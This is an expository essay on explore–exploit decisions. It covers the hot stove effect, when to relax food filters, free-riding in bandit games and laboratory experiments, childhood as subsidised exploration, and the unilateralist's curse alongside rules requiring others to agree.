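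The error arises because diners who overrate the restaurant keep eating there and find out what it is really like, while those who underrate it stay away and never do. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who go back less often after a bad result but don't stop altogether. Their low estimates also tend to last longer than their high ones, because they collect less evidence against the low ones.

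If every meal at the new restaurant had been worth exactly 8, all 1,000 diners would have gone back. The restaurant with variable meals has the same average but loses half of its customers. These diners are only avoiding places where they have eaten badly, but an observer might conclude that they dislike risk.

Denrell has used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and favouritism towards one's own group. An employer whose first recruit from a certain college does badly may never hire from there again. An employer whose first recruit does unusually well will hire more from there and learn that most are ordinary. Even if both employers start without prejudice, the first ends up with a false belief that she never tests.

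This effect is one reason the slow learners did well in Levinthal and Schliesmann's simulation. If each diner ate at the new restaurant twice before judging it, a quarter of them would give up on it instead of half. The drawback is that diners would eat an extra bad meal at restaurants that really are bad.

### When should a filter be relaxed?

When the worst result is a bad meal, the diner should occasionally go back to places she has rejected, especially if she has tried them only once and expects to live nearby for years.

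Foods that might be lethal need more care. Most of the 29 foods that the villagers reject are harmless, but nine are lethal and only two would improve their diet. A villager who tried one at random would have a 31 per cent chance of dying. To justify that risk, a better food would have to add more than 4.5 times the value of everything she already has.

A better test could recover some of these foods. Suppose a new test of the 29 rejected foods clears 18 of the 20 harmless ones, including both of the better ones, but also clears one lethal food. A food picked at random from the 19 cleared would then have a 5.3 per cent chance of being lethal. Trying one would be worth the risk if a better food added more than 50 per cent to the value of a villager's life.

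The villagers should judge these 19 foods separately from the 71 they already allowed. Each group contains one lethal food, so a newly cleared food is almost four times as likely to be lethal as one of the others. The villagers would miss this difference if they looked only at the combined risk of 2.2 per cent, or two lethal foods out of 90.

A filter should also become less strict when the usual option gets worse. In a famine, a villager's usual diet might be worth only 0.2 a day, while a better food would raise this to 1.5. The gain of 1.3 is 6.5 times what she has, so if she had nothing else to try, even a random choice from the original 29 rejected foods would be worth the risk.

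A third reason to relax a filter is that the danger has passed, but a long record without accidents doesn't show that it has. If nobody in the village has died of poisoning for 50 years, the rejected foods may be harmless, or the filter may be preventing deaths. To find out which, the villagers need evidence about the foods they don't eat, preferably from tests that don't involve eating them.

People can also be afraid of situations that were never dangerous in themselves. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which an anxious person doubts that she will be able to avoid danger later. She values a situation at

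$$(1-\beta) \times \text{best outcome} + \beta \times \text{worst outcome},$$

where $\beta$ measures her pessimism. Suppose she is one step from a danger worth −100 and could also walk away, which is worth 0. If $\beta$ is zero, she expects to walk away, so the situation doesn't frighten her. If $\beta$ is 0.5, she values it at −50. A place one step further back, from which she could again walk away, is then worth −25, and the place before that −12.5. She may start avoiding places several steps away from any danger, and so never learn that she could have walked away.

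Chronic pain can work in a similar way. Someone who avoids moving after an injury may not discover that moving no longer hurts. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that treatment should aim to make such fear more flexible rather than reduce fear in general, for example by helping patients distinguish what they can control from what they can't. Their experiment involved only healthy people, so this prediction still needs to be tested in patients.

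## Who bears the cost and the risk of exploring?

When a villager tries an unfamiliar food, her neighbours learn whether it is good to eat or deadly. They learn this safely and with little effort, while she takes the whole risk of being poisoned. Each villager would therefore prefer someone else to go first, and if they all wait, nobody tries the food.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies this by having several players face the same bandit problem and watch each other. Information is then a public good, since everyone can use the result of an experiment that only one person had to run, and players are tempted to rely on other people's experiments.

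### Why independent players stop too early

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a simpler version. Each player divides her time between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays $s$ per unit of time. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If it is good, it pays off at random moments, averaging more than $s$ per unit of time (call this average $g$), and if it is bad, it never pays anything. One of their examples is a group of health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug.

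A single success proves that the risky option is good, and the players become steadily less confident until one occurs. Suppose they start two-thirds sure that it is good. If a good option would have had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by now and they have seen no success, their confidence falls to one half.

When players should stop experimenting depends on whose payoffs count. Suppose the safe option yields $s = 1$ per unit of time, a good risky option yields $g = 2$ on average, and a player who used a good option full-time would have an even chance of a success before the game ended. If $p$ is the current belief that the risky option is good, experimenting yields $2p$ on average, which is $1 - 2p$ less per unit of time than playing safe. A short-sighted player, who cares only about her current payoff, stops when $p$ falls to 1/2.

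A patient player also considers the future. A success would raise her payoff from 1 to 2 for the rest of the game, and with these numbers the chance of one is worth $p$ per unit of time. She stops when $1 - 2p = p$, which is at 1/3. If four players act as a team, each experiment costs the same but benefits all four of them, so they stop when $1 - 2p = 4p$, at 1/6. The general formula for $N$ cooperating players is

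$$p^*_N = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu + N)(g - s) + \mu s},$$

where $\mu$ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes (here 1).

The table shows what this means for players who start out two-thirds sure. One unit of experimenting is the average time one player would need to get a success from a good option.

| Who decides | Belief at which experimenting stops | Total experimenting if nothing succeeds | Chance of giving up on a good option |
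|---|---|---|---|
| A short-sighted player | 1/2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| A patient player on her own | 1/3 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Four cooperating players | 1/6 | 2.3 | 10% |

Four patient players who each act in their own interest do no better than one. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, they never experiment once they think the probability that the option is good is below 1/3, so they give up on a good option 25 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

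They are also slower. Keller and colleagues' formulas imply that the four start holding back when the belief falls to about 48 per cent. At 40 per cent, each gives less than 5 per cent of her time to the risky option, so together they experiment less than a fifth as much as one of them would alone.

They can do better by taking turns as the pioneer, which speeds up learning. But if the number of turns is finite, the last pioneer has no reason to continue below 1/3. Keller and colleagues found that players could get close to 1/6 by switching roles infinitely often in ever shorter turns, so that nobody is last. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, call such equilibria a quirk of continuous time, because they have no counterpart if there is any minimum delay between decisions.

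### When players explore more

The result depends on a single success settling the question. If a success is encouraging but not conclusive, a pioneer has an extra reason to continue, because her success may persuade the others to start experimenting again and she can still learn from what they find. Bolton and Harris called this the "encouragement effect", and Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) shows that it can keep players experimenting beyond the point where a lone player would stop.

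Players can also threaten each other. In the best equilibria that Hörner and colleagues describe, everyone stops experimenting if one player shirks, so she loses all the information the others would have produced. If evidence arrives in small steps, this threat can remove free-riding completely. It fails when a single success proves that the risky option is good, because after a success everyone will use that option regardless of who shirked earlier.

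Keeping results private can also encourage exploration. In Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, two players take turns and see each other's choices but not the results. A player who keeps using the risky option might have had a success, which makes the other more willing to continue. Each therefore has a reason to keep using it after failing, to encourage the other. In any equilibrium where the players don't randomise, they experiment at least as much as would be best for the pair, and at most twice as much. If the results were public, they would stop where a lone player would.

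### Free-riding in the laboratory

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested Keller and colleagues' model on 100 people in groups of two or three. The safe option gave 10 points a second. A good risky option gave 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average. In some groups, the members' risky options were either all good or all bad, so members could learn from each other. In the others, each member's risky option was good or bad independently.

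In the range of beliefs where the model predicts free-riding, people who could learn from each other chose the risky option about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who couldn't. Before the first success, exactly one person was experimenting 63 per cent of the time in pairs who could learn from each other, compared with 20 per cent in the other pairs. This looks like the turn-taking in the model. But the pairs who could learn from each other also held back at the start, when they were still optimistic and, under the model, had no reason to free-ride.

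Even with free-riding, sharing information was valuable. Groups of three who could learn from each other earned an average of 1,420 points each, compared with 981 for those who couldn't. The difference was smaller and less certain for pairs.

In another experiment, free-riding largely disappeared. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, had people work in pairs in which one person's success paid both. People experimented more when their partners could see their effort, and more when they worked on one project than on two separate ones. In theory, sharing a partner's reward as well as the information should make free-riding worse, and seeing each other's effort should make it worse still, because a failure after a lot of effort is more discouraging. Brütt thinks people were setting an example for their partners. People who feel they belong to a team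 may therefore need less outside encouragement than the model suggests.

### Paying someone else to explore

A group can also pay its members to experiment. In the example with four players, someone who experiments at a belief of 1/6 loses 2/3 per unit of time and expects to gain only 1/6, a net loss of 1/2. The other three expect to gain 1/6 each, or 1/2 in total, so they could just afford a subsidy that covers her net loss.

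Governments subsidise research partly for this reason. Hörner and colleagues discuss a model of research subsidies by Besanko, Tong and Wu, in which a funding agency can overcome free-riding if raising public money costs no more than the amount raised. If taxes also damage the economy, even a well-designed subsidy may leave firms investing too little. The agency also has to know whether the people it pays are exploring or doing what they would have done anyway.

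March noted that whoever pays for research may not be the one who gains from it. Gopnik gives the example of Xerox, which missed much of the return on successful research at its Palo Alto centre. Her husband, Alvy Ray Smith, helped design one of the first computers that could make colour pictures while working there, but Xerox let him go because its business was black-and-white copiers. The centre also developed much of the mouse-and-windows interface, which Xerox's executives ignored and Microsoft used.

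### Childhood as subsidised exploration

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), Gopnik argues that human childhood evolved partly as a protected time for exploring. Parents, grandparents and other carers have to provide the food that children can't produce themselves. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20 per cent for an adult.

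This arrangement avoids one kind of free-riding, because the child who explores grows into the adult who uses what she learned. The carers support someone else's learning, but most are relatives, so they have an evolutionary interest in the child's success. Carers also reduce the danger of exploring. Adult rats avoid a signal that leads to a shock, but young rats will approach it, especially when their mother is present. Gopnik reports a similar finding in preschool children.

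Exploring can help children learn things that adults miss. In one experiment, people chose whether to put blocks on a machine, knowing that some would earn a reward and others would cause a loss. Black striped blocks caused losses, but white striped blocks and black spotted ones did not. After one loss, adults tended to assume, for example, that all black blocks caused losses. They then avoided black blocks and never found out they were wrong, which is the hot stove effect again. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks, so they lost more but learned the rule.

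There are other explanations for a long childhood. A large brain may take longer to grow, or children may need the time to learn hunting and other adult skills from their elders. Gopnik accepts that adults do better than children on almost all laboratory tasks, and that children are worse at making useful new tools. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* also reports that children tend to explore more than adults, but that the reason for the later change is still unclear.

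There is some evidence that protection matters for exploration. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* describes two studies of about 80 children each. In both, children who reported more unpredictable lives were less likely to choose the option that would teach them more. This correlation fits Gopnik's account, but it doesn't show that unpredictability causes children to explore less. It may also be sensible for a child to explore less if what she learns may soon stop being true.

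### Deaths that others can learn from

A subsidy can compensate a pioneer for lost time or money, but not for her death. This matters because a group can gain from trials that its members should refuse. A forager with a long future should eat an unfamiliar mushroom only if her expected gain from a better food, $q\Delta$, is greater than her expected loss from dying, $ds$. If 100 villagers would all benefit from her discovery, the trial is worthwhile for the village as a whole if $100q\Delta > ds$.

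Suppose the mushroom has a 10 per cent chance of making everyone's life 50 per cent better. The forager's own limit is again a 5 per cent chance of death. For the village, the expected gain is worth five lives, so by this calculation one person should eat the mushroom even if it has a 90 per cent chance of killing them. Few people would conclude that the villagers may force the forager to eat it. Adding up the gains and losses leaves out the fact that one person bears the whole loss and gets a hundredth of the gain.

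If someone does volunteer, the village can learn a lot with very few deaths. Suppose the villagers want to try ten new foods, each with a 5 per cent chance of being deadly. If one volunteer tastes each food first, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 in total. If the whole village eats each new food together at a feast, there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone will die.

Sending one person first works only if the others wait long enough and can tell what killed her. If a food causes a fatal disease ten years later, the whole village may be eating it by the time the first taster falls ill. The danger must also be limited to the person who goes first. A villager who catches an infectious disease from a new animal may infect others before anybody knows she is ill.

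Shared risks are worse than separate ones even when the average number of deaths is the same. Suppose each of 100 villagers has a separate 1 per cent chance of dying in a given year. On average one of them dies, and births can make up for the loss. Now suppose instead that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 100. The average for the year is still one death, but if the risk continues, the village has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. The disaster would leave nobody to learn from it, and everything later generations would have had would be lost too.

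### When one person can act for everyone

Free-riding leads to too little exploration when the explorer bears the burden and everyone benefits. There may be too much exploration when any one person can cause harm that falls on everyone. In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

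Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) discuss this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and it is in fact harmful. If each has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging it to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the $N$ people takes it is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

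If five people each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 41 per cent. With 20, the number of countries in the paper's imaginary example of cooling the planet with aerosols, it is 88 per cent.

Even if these people all want what is best for everyone and make unbiased estimates, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

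The calculation overstates the danger if people make the same mistakes. If all five rely on the same study, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone acts is still 10 per cent.

People can reduce the risk without talking to each other if each asks what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which the true values of possible projects average zero, and typically differ from that average by as much as people misjudge them. If only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two can, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, only if it is above the typical error. But people need to know roughly how many others could act, and the method fails if one of them ignores it.

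### Requiring others to agree

The alternative is a rule about who has to agree to a step. The table compares three such rules for five people who each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a step, whether it is harmful or beneficial.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
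| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone's consent reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, citing vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, requiring everyone to agree is better than a majority vote only if a harmful step does more than about 47 times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. That could be true of a step that might kill everyone, but it is unlikely to be true of most experiments. A veto is especially harmful when the present situation is dangerous.

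Scientists have sometimes agreed to delay risky research. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists stopped their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

Agreement is harder when the participants have less in common. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the climate. Four promise to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It is also unclear who should have a vote. If only those able to act can vote, that excludes the millions of people they might harm, as well as anyone who never developed the means to act because she thought the idea was so bad.

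A more general objection is that progress often depends on people who act without permission. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such people, and Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet, though a vote that included the public might have favored the leak.

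Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suggest that acting alone may have done good in the past because people otherwise deferred too much to authority, and that scientists may be less deferential now. Neither reply shows that mavericks have done more harm than good. But even a good record would be weak evidence about steps that could kill everyone, since nobody would have survived to record a failure.
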